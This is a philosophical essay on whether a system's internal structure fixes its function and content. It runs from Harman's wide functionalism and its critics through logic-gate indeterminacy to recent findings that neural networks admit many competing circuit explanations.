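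For the coin detector, the upkeep standard has to include the owner, who uses the takings to pay for stock, electricity and repairs. A quarter-balboa helps pay for these and a slug doesn't. But US money is legal tender in Panama, so a US quarter helps just as much, and the standard counts both coins as correct there. Dennett says that US quarters count as slugs in Panama, which makes sense only if the owner wants nothing but balboas. The standard works badly for the radar aimer, since shooting down planes does little to maintain the aimer. It works better for the chance-formed person, whose heart and lungs have functions from the first few minutes. But it doesn't settle whether the person means H₂O or XYZ by "water", because H₂O keeps your body alive, XYZ keeps your counterpart's alive, and the person is a duplicate of both.

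Harman often writes as though the interpreter chooses the normal context, as when he says that the colour seen by a brain in space depends on "what is taken as" normal. If interpreters could choose freely, no machine would ever have to count as failing. The owner of a coin detector that accepted slugs could say that it was meant to collect slugs. But Harman limits the choice to contexts in which the system would actually work. He says that concepts "really must be capable of functioning appropriately", and refuses to count a pane of glass as a mind merely because somebody could match its states to Einstein's. This limit can still leave more than one context to choose from, since the coin detector would work in either country and the three-rule thermostat would also work as a heater or a tank drain.

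Harman can't think that the interpreter's choice alone settles which context is normal. He states flatly that the newly arrived traveller has a false belief about the ocean, although the traveller's concept would work well on Twin Earth. So he must think something rules out Twin Earth as the normal context on the first day, and the obvious candidate is the traveller's past life on Earth. His examples fit together best if a person's history and habitual surroundings fix the normal context where they can, and the interpreter chooses only where they are missing or conflict.

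### What the arbitrariness costs Harman

Harman can admit, with little damage to his account, that nobody can date the change in the traveller's thoughts. There is also no particular day on which a child becomes an adult. Fred Dretske ran into difficulty because he needed a similar boundary to be sharp. He had proposed that a creature's internal states acquire definite meanings while it is learning, and can misrepresent things only afterwards. Dennett reports that Fodor wondered whether a whistle blows at the end of the learning period. Harman doesn't need a sharp boundary, because he accepts that for a while both descriptions of the traveller's thoughts are fair.

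The chance-formed person is a harder case, because nothing about this person favours either description at the start. Harman suggests a way to think about such cases elsewhere in the same essay. Greenwich lies at zero degrees longitude, but equally true descriptions of the Earth would give it another number. Geographical reality, he says, is what all the true and complete descriptions have in common. By this test, being about H₂O isn't a real feature of the thoughts of the person in space. What the acceptable interpretations share would still be real, for instance that the thoughts are about a liquid that people drink and not a kind of tree.

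A property can depend on which background conditions we choose and still be a matter of fact. Harman's example is solubility. How fast a substance dissolves depends on the temperature and purity of the water, the air pressure and the amount of vibration, so whether we call it soluble depends on which conditions we treat as normal. Yet a chemist who states the conditions is reporting a fact. It is also a fact that the box on the bench would follow planes if connected to radar and guns, and geese if connected to the ornithologists' equipment. But these facts don't show which arrangement is normal, and without knowing that, we can't say whether a box that fires at a goose has made a mistake.

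Harman extends the point from thought to experience. He imagines a brain that forms by chance in space. The physical events in it match those in a person on Earth who is looking at a clear sky, and also those in someone who has fully adapted to colour-reversing lenses and is looking at the yellow sky of another planet. Harman says there is no nonarbitrary answer to whether the brain experiences blue or yellow. Many people will reject this, even if they accept that a stranger's word has no definite reference until an interpreter picks a background. Harman replies that his critics are assuming that experience has an intrinsic quality, which he denies.

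The admission most damages Harman's case against narrow functionalism. He rejected that doctrine because nothing inside a radio receiver determines which currents are leaks. A narrow theorist can now answer that nothing in the receiver's present surroundings determines this either, until someone specifies which surroundings are normal. The two boxes on the bench have the same insides and the same present surroundings, yet they differ in function. This answer supports the fixing claim, because if a system's inside and its present surroundings together don't fix its function, the inside alone doesn't either. But Harman also claimed that the wide view supplies the distinctions that the narrow view lacks, and it can do this only by drawing on a history, an owner's purpose or an interpreter's choice.

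## Arguments that the internal account is enough

A psychologist might prefer to do without a wide description if it depends on a history, an owner's purpose or an interpreter's choice. Several philosophers have argued that she can, because everything that moves a person or a machine at a given moment is already inside. Some of them think that psychologists need only the internal account. Others think that it can stand on its own, alongside a separate theory of the surroundings. Harman rejected both positions.

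### The computer that dreams

Fodor gave the best-known defence of methodological solipsism in a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He assumes that thinking is a kind of computation. A computer handles symbols according to their shape, so what they refer to and whether they are true cannot affect what it does next. Fodor calls this the formality condition. If the mind is a computer whose sense organs write symbols into its memory, its next step depends only on which symbols are there, not on whether an eye or a deceiving demon at a typewriter wrote them.

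Fodor's example is a program that Terry Winograd described in 1971, which operated on a small world of toy blocks. It could stack the blocks on command, report where they were, and discuss its plans more or less in English, but the blocks didn't exist. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor calls the machine "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He concludes that all its beliefs were false and that this didn't affect how it ran.

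This example weakens Harman's position less than it seems to. It shows that the program can run without blocks, which Harman never denied, and his wide explanations may appeal to a merely possible environment. Winograd had to imagine blocks to know how to fill the memory. Someone who had the program's symbols but didn't know they stood for blocks would be as puzzled as a reader of Harman's A, B and C.

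Fodor also argues from prediction. Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, he will probably call at her house. But if he believes she is in Latvia, we can't predict that he will ring her bell, even though it is still true of the girl next door that he wants to meet her. Similarly, Oedipus courts a woman he thinks of as Jocasta, and would act very differently if he thought of her as his mother. People's actions depend on how they represent things, and Fodor argues that differences in how they represent things must be differences in their internal symbols.

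This is a good argument against the view that psychologists need to know only which object a thought is about. But Harman's wide descriptions include both internal states and surroundings, so he can say that "Jocasta" and "my mother" play different roles in Oedipus's reasoning. Fodor's cases show that psychologists need to describe internal states, but not that they can ignore everything else.

Fodor accepts that a strictly formal psychology can't study knowing or seeing, because both involve the world. Nobody can know something false or see something that isn't there. He grants that a second psychology could in principle connect thoughts with the things they are about, but he doubts that scientists will ever have one. To state laws about thoughts of salt, they would need the correct scientific description of salt, and the same goes for everything else people think about, so this psychology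 would have to wait for the other sciences to finish. Harman's explanations don't need to meet such a high standard. An engineer doesn't need a finished theory of heat to explain why a thermostat responds to a room above 72 degrees.

### Duplicates and a drowning

Harman presents a second argument, which doesn't depend on comparing minds with computers. It concerns a man called Albert and all his possible duplicates, each in different surroundings. Albert sees a tree, while one duplicate hallucinates a tree, another is a brain in a vat, and a third lives on Twin Earth. If they all receive the same sensory input, they all respond the same way. Their mental states differ in what they are about and whether they count as seeing, but these differences don't affect the response. So, the argument goes, only what they all have in common can explain it.

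Harman attributes this reasoning to William Lycan's 1984 book, among others. Stich had used a similar argument in 1978. He reasoned that an exact physical replica put in a man's place would behave just as the man would have, so psychologists should ignore any property the man has and the replica lacks, such as having met his wife.

Harman agrees that the duplicates share what he calls narrow beliefs and that they respond alike, but he rejects the conclusion, arguing that "the narrowest explanation is not always the relevant explanation". In his analogy, Charles pushes Bob out of a boat and Bob drowns. Bob would have drowned whoever had pushed him, but that doesn't show that Charles's push wasn't the cause. Officials investigating the death would care more that Charles pushed him than that some force sent him overboard.

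The two cases do have the same logical form. Somebody's push would have been enough for Bob's drowning, and Albert's narrow state would have been enough for his behavior, but in neither case does this show that the more specific condition explains nothing. However, Charles's arms supplied the force that moved Bob, whereas the fact that Albert's thoughts are about H₂O and not XYZ adds no force to his muscles. A defender of narrow psychology could compare this fact to Charles's coming from Leeds, which is true of the man who pushed Bob but irrelevant to the drowning.

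Harman can answer that relevance depends on what we want to know. A court needs Charles's name, while a boatbuilder deciding how high to make the rail needs only the strength of the push. So the analogy shows that the surroundings can be relevant even if an internal state would have been enough, but it doesn't show that psychologists are more like the court than the boatbuilder. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, treats them more like the boatbuilder. He considers the case for wide content weak in every form of psychology, although he finds wide content perfectly appropriate for some everyday purposes. To disagree with him, Harman has to rely on his earlier claim that psychologists want to explain functions. The drowning example helps defend that claim but doesn't add to the case for it.

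A more promising reply is that the duplicates may not do the same thing. Albert drinks water, his duplicate on Twin Earth drinks XYZ, and the brain in the vat doesn't drink anything. Their behaviour is the same only if we describe it as a pattern of outgoing nerve signals. Fodor anticipated this point and replied that nobody can explain everything under every description. When Elizabeth is rude to Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, she insults the man she will marry, but we don't expect a psychologist to explain why she insulted her future husband.

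That is fair enough for Elizabeth, whose marriage is still in the future, but less convincing for drinking. A thirsty person may lift a glass with either hand, use a straw or bend down to a tap, and the main thing these movements share is that water ends up in the person's mouth. A narrow theorist can say that they all serve the same internal goal, but will struggle to describe that goal without mentioning a drink.

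The argument also takes the duplicates' sensory input as given. Ordinarily, what Albert senses next depends on how his surroundings respond to what he does. His duplicates will keep matching him only if their surroundings respond in the same way to every movement, which in the vat would require an extraordinarily good machine. The internal account explains how Albert responds to each signal, but not why the signals arrive in that order. The same is true of Harman's thermostat, whose three rules don't describe how its output affects the room and therefore its next input.

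### Cutting the role off at the skin

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, claims that internal facts form a distinct part of meaning, though not that they are enough for it. He also says that Harman's theory may turn out to be the same as his own under another name.

The two men disagree about how far a concept's role extends. For Block, it begins when something stimulates the sense organs and ends with a bodily movement, or perhaps with a signal leaving the motor cortex. For Harman, the role of the concept *red* also includes the red things that a person sees. Block calls the first kind of role "short-armed" and the second "long-armed". His own *two-factor theory* combines a short-armed role with reference, which connects words to things in the world. The two factors can vary independently:

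| Pair of sentences | Same internal role? | Same reference? |
|---|---|---|
| "I am in danger of being run over", said by Block and by you | yes | no |
| "I am in danger" and "Ned Block is in danger", both said by Block | no | yes |
| "Water is wet", said on Earth and on Twin Earth | yes | no |
| "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" (two names for one man) | no | yes |

Block wants a separate internal factor because it is usually a better guide than reference to what people will do. If he believes that he himself is about to be run over, he will jump aside, but if he believes only that Ned Block is about to be run over, he may stay where he is, since he might think he is Napoleon. Two people who each think "I am in danger" will both jump, although their beliefs are about different people. Block allows that reference is sometimes the better guide. If people tend to avoid wide open spaces however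 they think of them, we can predict that Fred will take the street without knowing whether he thinks of the open space as "that" or as "Copley Square".

Block objects that Harman's long-armed roles, which extend beyond the skin, have to keep getting longer. Harman appeals to a traveller's normal context to explain why the traveller, who has just landed on Twin Earth, has a false belief about the ocean. He includes experts who can tell an elm from a beech to explain how people who can't still mean elms by "elm". Block then imagines someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle and gets most of it wrong. This person can still refer to Aristotle, so Harman's role would have to extend through a long chain of speakers to ancient Greece. It would then contain everything that philosophers usually put in a theory of reference. Removing the part of the role outside the skin leaves Block's short-armed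 role. If the removed part is a familiar theory of reference, the difference between Harman's theory and Block's is "merely verbal".

If that is right, Block's theory needs the surroundings as much as Harman's does, so it does not help the view that the internal account is enough. Block himself says that the internal role determines how a word refers, but not what it refers to. He illustrates this with Saul Kripke's example of Moses. Suppose that the man behind the biblical stories was an Egyptian fig merchant who did none of the things they describe. We would say that Moses didn't do those things, not that he never existed. Block thinks we can learn from such examples, by reflection alone, that a name refers to whoever has the right causal connection to our use of it, but we can't learn who that person was that way.

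Block and Harman still disagree about whether the internal part is independent. Harman accepts a notion of narrow function if we reach it by abstracting from the wide one. Block's chopping does this, since it starts with the long arm. To show that the short arm is independent, Block would have to identify it without first looking at the long one, and mistakes make this difficult. Block (1998) acknowledges in *Semantics, conceptual role* that people mistake coyotes for dogs, but that they also make faulty inferences, which happen inside the skin. If someone answers 5 when asked for 57 + 65, she may mean addition and have made a slip, or she may mean an operation that matches addition except in this one case, where 5 is the right answer.

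This is the leaky radio problem again, but inside the head. A list of the steps a person takes doesn't show which of them are errors. Block mentions two possible solutions. One is to look at how the person is disposed to correct herself, although he notes a doubt about whether this would always distinguish the two meanings. The other is to idealise away the errors, as physicists ignore friction when they describe falling bodies. If either worked, Block would have the internal standard of correctness that Harman says is impossible.

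The two-factor theory also has to explain how its two factors fit together. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked in 1992 why there couldn't be a sentence with the inferential role of "Water is greenish" that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that nothing in his approach restricts which roles can go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both faces the same question. Harman answers more directly that the long-armed role of "Water is greenish" includes seeing greenish water, so a thought with that role could hardly be about the number 3.

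A remark by Loewer suggests another reason an internal factor is attractive. A reader can understand a French sentence by translating it into the language she thinks in, but she can't understand that language by translating it into another, or the translating would never end. In his 1982 comments on Harman, quoted in Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Loewer called the question of how we understand the language we think in "a peculiar one" and wrote that conceptual role semantics clarifies it. According to that theory, a person understands the symbols of her own thought if they work in the right way. But this is no reason to prefer short arms, since the symbols could work in the right way partly because of how they connect with what she sees and does.

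### Choosing a capacity to explain

Cummins's account of causal-role functions, published thirteen years before Harman's "Wide Functionalism", offers a way to separate a radio's working currents from its leaks without mentioning a designer, a history or a habitat. On this account, the working currents are the ones an engineer needs to mention to explain how the radio turns a signal at the aerial into movements of the loudspeaker, and the leaks are the ones she can leave out.

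Cummins also replies to the objection that she could just as well have explained the radio's heat. He thinks an explanation of this type is more interesting if the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole system's ability and different in kind from it, and if the parts are organised in a complicated way. Explaining the heat does poorly by all three measures. The radio gets warm because its parts get warm, and it would still get warm if someone rearranged many of them. Explaining the loudspeaker's movements does much better. No single part could produce them from the signal, the parts do quite different jobs, and a few wrong connections would silence the set.

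So an engineer who had never heard of broadcasting would have a good reason to concentrate on the loudspeaker. That reason comes from the inside of the radio and the signals at its boundary, so this is a stronger answer to Harman than pointing out that the engineer is free to choose.

However, choosing which capacity to explain sometimes requires looking at the system's context. The drinks machine and the egg packer have the same table of states, so a measure of how complicated the organisation is can't distinguish between the two readings. The air-conditioner in the hut on the humid island both cools the air and drips water, and both effects depend on the same compressor, refrigerant and cold coils. To choose between them, an engineer has to ask what the owner bought it for.

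Cummins's account also has trouble with broken parts. A burnt-out valve can't amplify, so it contributes nothing to the capacity being explained. By his definition, amplifying is then no longer the valve's function, and we can't say the valve is failing to perform it. The engineer can avoid this problem by comparing the radio with how it worked last week, or with others from the same factory. Neither comparison requires her to know about listeners, but both require facts that the radio's present operation doesn't supply. She also needs to know which of the two conditions is the right one, since a radio that hummed loudly last week and is quiet today has changed, but we wouldn't call it broken.

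### Marr's visual filter

Frances Egan tries to separate the internal account from the surroundings in a real scientific theory. Her main example in *How to Think about Mental Content* is an early stage of seeing in David Marr's influential 1982 computational theory of vision. At this stage, a filter takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and finds where it changes sharply.

The filter first blurs the image slightly to remove fine grain by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian. It then uses an operation called the Laplacian to calculate how the rate of change of brightness is changing. The whole calculation is ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is the Gaussian, ∇² is the Laplacian and ∗ stands for applying the combined filter at every point.

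A single row of brightness values shows the idea. For each position, add the values on either side and subtract twice the value in the middle:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness after blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Result | – | 0 | 4 | 8 | −8 | −4 | 0 | – |

At position 4 the result is 26 + 10 − 28 = 8, and at position 5 it is 30 + 14 − 52 = −8. The sign changes between these positions, where the brightness rises most steeply. Marr called such a point a *zero-crossing*, and his theory uses zero-crossings to detect edges.

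The numbers in this arithmetic don't have to stand for brightness. If they were heights along a road, the same calculation would find the steepest stretch. Egan argues that the filter would compute the same function in a brain in a vat, on a planet where light behaved differently, or in an ear. She makes the same point about Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for things. In their model, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A mariner who knows the distance and direction from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure can use the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

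Egan holds that this mathematical description determines what kind of mechanism the filter is. She calls statements about edges part of an "intentional gloss", which scientists add to explain how the mechanism helps somebody see. Philosophers dispute whether a device's physical states determine which function it computes. If the physical states do determine this, Egan's description is much more informative than Harman's three rules, because an engineer who recognised the filter would know that it picks out abrupt changes and ignores steady ones, whatever the numbers stand for.

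Other philosophers had already argued about whether Marr's own theory is internal. Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that it is not. He imagined an animal with a visual state normally caused by thin shadows but sometimes by cracks of the same shape, and a physically identical animal in a world that has such cracks but no such shadows. According to Burge, the state represents a shadow in the first animal and a crack in the second. Since the animals are the same inside, he concluded that Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by the surroundings in which they normally occur.

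Gabriel Segal replied to Burge in 1989 that a follower of Marr would have no good reason to assign such specific contents. The animals' visual systems don't distinguish cracks from shadows, so Segal argued that the state represents a broader category that includes both, which he called a "crackdow". On this reading, the two animals represent the same thing despite their different surroundings. Segal's reading fits what the animals can discriminate, but Burge's better fits the fact that the second animal has never encountered a shadow of that kind and has no use for a state that covers them.

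Egan adapts Segal's example to argue that labels for what a mechanism represents are not part of the computational theory. She imagines a visual mechanism that tracks edges on Earth, while its exact duplicate tracks shadows on a Twin Earth where light behaves differently. A publisher wants to sell one textbook on both planets, so the writer calls what the mechanism represents an "edgedow". Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to learn how the mechanism helps them see. The new word also depends on the environment, since the same mechanism might track something else on a third planet. Egan concludes that scientists choose such labels partly to suit their audience.

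Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan and denies that a notion of content plays any part in Marr's theory. He holds that saying an internal structure represents an edge is only an informal way of sorting structures by their role in processing. Egan replies that Marr set out to explain how we see what is where, and nobody can describe that ability without mentioning things in the world, so a theory that didn't connect with those things would no longer address what it was supposed to explain.

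The mathematical account explains what the filter will do with any image, even in surroundings where the animal couldn't use the result to find its way. But it doesn't explain why the result helps anyone see. To explain that, Egan adds a fact about our environment. When sharp changes in brightness occur at the same place under several degrees of blurring, there is usually something physically significant, such as an object's edge or a change in the lighting. She counts facts like this as part of the theory itself, not merely part of the gloss.

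Egan also has to refer to the task of seeing to say that the filter has misled someone. An Ames room distorts the light so that people misjudge the space, but the filter computes the same function there as always. Its output counts as a mistake only because the person was trying to see the shape of the room. So although Egan describes the mechanism narrowly, she agrees with Harman that we need to know about the surroundings to understand how it succeeds or fails at its job.

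### How surroundings can explain behaviour

In *Functionalism and broad content* (1988), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered an account of how something outside a person could explain what the person does, even if internal states directly cause all of it. They argued that one thing can explain another without directly producing it, by ensuring that something or other will produce it. They called this a *program explanation*.

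For example, a bus arrives late on a snowy morning because a lorry has skidded across the road ahead of it. The snow delayed the bus only indirectly. But if that lorry hadn't skidded, another vehicle probably would have, so we learn more about why the bus was late from the snow than from knowing which lorry skidded.

The same idea applies to Albert. Suppose he walks to a nearby spring to drink every day for a year. A physiologist could in principle trace the nerve signals that moved his legs on each trip. They would differ from day to day, depending on where he started and what was in his way. The fact that he wants water and knows where the spring is explains why he got there every day despite these differences. This explanation doesn't compete with the physiologist's, any more than the snow competes with the lorry. It answers the argument from duplicates more directly than the drowning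 does, because it accepts that internal states produce every movement.

A defender of the narrow view can reply that Albert's duplicate in a vat, with the same wants and apparent memories, would send the same signals on any given day. That is true as long as the machine feeds it the right sensations. But Albert doesn't need a machine to reach the spring. If the spring moved twenty yards down the hill, he would see this and walk the extra distance. His brain would send his legs different signals, but he would still get his drink.

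## Formal results on how far structure fixes interpretation

Nobody could list every way of interpreting the signals in Albert's brain, but for a very simple device we can write out the rival interpretations and check whether its structure rules any of them out. In 2001, the philosopher Oron Shagrir described an electrical gate that has two inputs and one output and responds to three voltage ranges. *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (Harbecke and Shagrir, 2019) sets the ranges at 0 to 2.5 volts (low), 2.5 to 5 volts (middle) and 5 to 10 volts (high). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

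To use the gate for ordinary logic, an engineer has to sort the three ranges into two symbols, 0 and 1. If low is 0 and high is 1, the middle range could still go with either:

| Inputs (in either order) | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
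| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If middle counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both descriptions are correct, and an engineer who had measured every voltage would have no reason to prefer one of them. A second gate in the same paper computes OR on one grouping and XOR on the other. (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.)

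The middle range isn't essential. In 2010 Mark Sprevak discussed a gate that uses only 0 and 5 volts and outputs 5 volts only if both inputs are at 5. It computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1, and OR if 5 volts stands for 0.

The function of these gates is even less settled than that of Harman's thermostat. Everyone agrees on the thermostat's program, and only its job is in doubt, but a gate's voltages don't even settle which logical operation it performs. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have treated two problems here as one. One of the two is how to group a system's physical states.

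### AND, OR or neither

Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) argues that a system's computation depends partly on what its states represent. Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that the inside of the gate isn't enough to settle what it computes, but he doesn't think we need to mention representation. He looks at how a device normally interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as the keyboard that sends signals to a processor, or the sense receptors and muscle fibres at either end of a nervous system. Joe Dewhurst thinks the physical structure is enough. On his view, the gate performs an operation more basic than AND or OR, and the voltages determine which operation that is.

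Dewhurst's answer is the simplest, and the three-range table is indeed unambiguous. Shagrir objects that this answer makes it hard to say that two different machines perform the same computation. Harbecke and Shagrir imagine a perfect copy of a person, except that one neuron has three stable states instead of two. If the finest physical differences count, the two brains have different computational structures, even if the third state never affects what the person does. Dewhurst could reply that scientists are free to ignore the third state when it doesn't matter, but they would then need to know what the neuron contributes to, which may require looking outside the neuron.

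Harbecke and Shagrir argue against Piccinini with the example of an aircraft marshaller who hears beeps through headphones. He raises both arms if he hears a beep in each ear, and one arm if he hears a beep in only one. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when he raises both arms, and assume he is stretching or getting ready if he raises just one. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots lift off again if he raises one arm or both. So the marshaller computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, although the headphones and his arms work the same way in both places.

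A real marshaller would know where he was, so his brain would differ between the two jobs. Harbecke and Shagrir avoid this by stipulating that he learns no new rules for the carrier. Piccinini could also reply that the pilots are part of the marshaller's immediate surroundings. That would deal with this example, but in another the relevant difference could lie further away, and Piccinini would have to extend the surroundings again. Block made a similar complaint about Harman's long-armed roles.

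Harbecke and Shagrir don't conclude that an explanation has to trace every connection between a system and the world. If the marshaller sat in the tower and pressed buttons to make a robot raise its arms, he would perform the same computation through a different mechanism. We need to know which differences in the signal matter to the pilots. In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond uses colour vision as a case study to make a related argument, that the environment determines which parts of a brain's causal structure count as its wiring diagram.

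The gate poses a problem for Egan, who holds that a mathematical description specifies what a mechanism is and that statements about what it represents are only a gloss. Shagrir objects, as she puts it in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that if content sometimes determines which function a system computes, then the mathematical description is partly a gloss too. She could adopt Dewhurst's answer and describe the gate as computing a function of three values. But a scientist who then called it an AND gate would be relying on something besides the voltages.

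### A war, a chess game and a renamed loop

The same problem arises for whole programs. Fodor pointed out in 1978 that a program simulating the Six-Day War and one simulating a chess game could be identical once translated into machine code. A number in memory that changes from 1 to 0 might record the loss of a tank battalion or the capture of a knight. Fodor was arguing against the idea that a program supplies the meaning of its own symbols.

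Fodor admitted that such a coincidence would be unlikely, but he needed only its possibility to support what amounts to the fixing claim. We learn much less from it about the inference claim. Chess has 64 squares, six kinds of piece and strictly alternating moves, so someone who knew the game might well recognise it in the compiled program. The same program could fit only a very unusual war, in which the armies took turns.

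Programmers can easily overlook the problem because they read their own labels. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that artificial intelligence researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the program understood something. He recommended renaming the main loop "G0034", which would not change how the program runs, and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

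McDermott's test exposes labels that the program's structure doesn't support. It can't show which of two labels is right when the structure supports both equally well, since Fodor's war and chess programs would be identical after the renaming. Anyone applying the test also has to know what understanding would involve, and can usually read the program's English input and output. So passing the test wouldn't show that a reader could identify a program's subject without outside knowledge.

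### Does a rock run every program?

Putnam argued in a 1988 book that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a certain simple kind, and John Searle wrote a couple of years later that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, we would learn nothing about an object from the fact that it implements a program.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, going through A, B, A, B over four seconds. A rock lying in the sun changes slightly all the time, so it is in a different physical state at each second. We can call these states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. We could match it to any other sequence just as easily, because we chose the definitions after seeing what the rock did.

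David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would have happened in other circumstances. Even on a day when C never occurs, it must be true that Harman's thermostat would have responded to C with Y, but the definitions of A and B cover only the four states that the rock passed through. Chalmers found that this requirement wasn't quite enough, because an object containing something like a clock and an adjustable dial could meet it for every program without inputs. He therefore also required a program's separate variables to correspond to separate parts of the object, each with the right effects on the others. A word processor has thousands of such variables, and a wall is extremely unlikely to have parts that interact in the same way.

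This reply blocks the claim that everything implements everything, but it doesn't show that each object implements only one computation. The three-level gate would respond correctly to every pair of inputs under either grouping, including pairs it never receives, so it meets Chalmers's requirements both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement many computations at once.

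### Mapping a neural network to any algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) observes that old questions in the philosophy of computation have returned in research on neural networks. It bases its account of implementation on *causal abstraction*. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

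Suppose a language model is given a sentence that names Juana, then Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". An algorithm could get this right by storing whether the giver was named first or second, then outputting the other person's name. To test whether the model works this way, researchers also run it on a sentence in which the giver is named first. They copy the part of the internal state from that run that they think stores the giver's position, and insert it into the run on the first sentence. If they are right, the model should now output "Kristi". The percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

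The fact may not correspond to any particular neuron, so the researchers first convert the neurons' values into a new set of numbers, using a reversible formula called an *alignment map*. They then swap some of these numbers and convert the set back into neuron values. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice do little more than rotate the coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

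1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Every layer of the network keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
3. Some state of every layer can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers, so the theorem doesn't imply that a chess program can be interpreted as a war simulation. But if several algorithms give those answers, the test can't determine which one the network uses.

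Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They tested the algorithm for sentences like the one about Juana on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. With a complicated map, the researchers still reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on every size of model before training, when its parameters were random. With linear maps, they came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

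The map itself may have been doing the task, much as the rock's apparent computation came entirely from the definitions of A and B. An additional experiment supports this. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data. Requiring a map to work on new names would therefore exclude some of the spurious matches, although Sutter and colleagues don't claim it would exclude all of them. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, even their complicated map couldn't match the network to one of the three algorithms. They think a larger map might have succeeded.

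Restricting the map to linear formulas helps only if the network encodes information linearly, and researchers have found some information that networks encode nonlinearly. Linearity also doesn't guarantee that a match is genuine. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that certain linear maps can link unrelated features, for example by making the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural.

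### Tens of thousands of explanations

Even without such complicated maps, a network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check the possibilities exhaustively. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

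They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or *circuits*, that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit wherever its activity allowed this. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started with two algorithms and looked for neurons whose states matched the algorithms' steps and had the same effects when swapped. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

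Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The first method's figures are undercounts, because the researchers tested only the smaller circuits and left out interpretations in which several neurons together act as one gate. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

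Two explanations count as incompatible here if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, even if they differ over only one neuron. Many of the 45,543 may therefore be close variants. All of them describe the network as computing XOR, which the researchers knew because they had trained it to. The result is about how the network computes XOR, not what anyone would use it for. It still affects Harman's argument, because he assumed that there is a narrow account to give. There is only one complete list of the network's connections and activity, but there may be thousands of ways to summarise it as an algorithm.

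It's less clear how far this applies to large language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent for a given task but much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent within it.

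### Richer connections, fewer readings

Dennett predicted in *True Believers* that a thermostat would have fewer plausible interpretations as it became more complex. Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks have more explanations, but this was a different kind of complexity. They added neurons while the network went on computing XOR, which created more places where it could do the same computation. Dennett adds eyes, ears and a fuel-buying routine to the thermostat, and an interpretation has to make sense of all of them at once. In a test closer to Dennett's case, the researchers gave a network of fixed size more logic gates to compute, and the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

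An unlabelled road map shows how this can happen. Suppose it has four towns joined in a ring, and we want to match them to four real towns. We can do this in eight ways, because we can rotate the map into four positions and also turn it over. If we add a village on a side road from one town, only two ways remain. If we then add a side road with two villages from a neighbouring town, only one remains. To find that match, we still need to know that the drawing represents roads, and we need a labelled map of the area.

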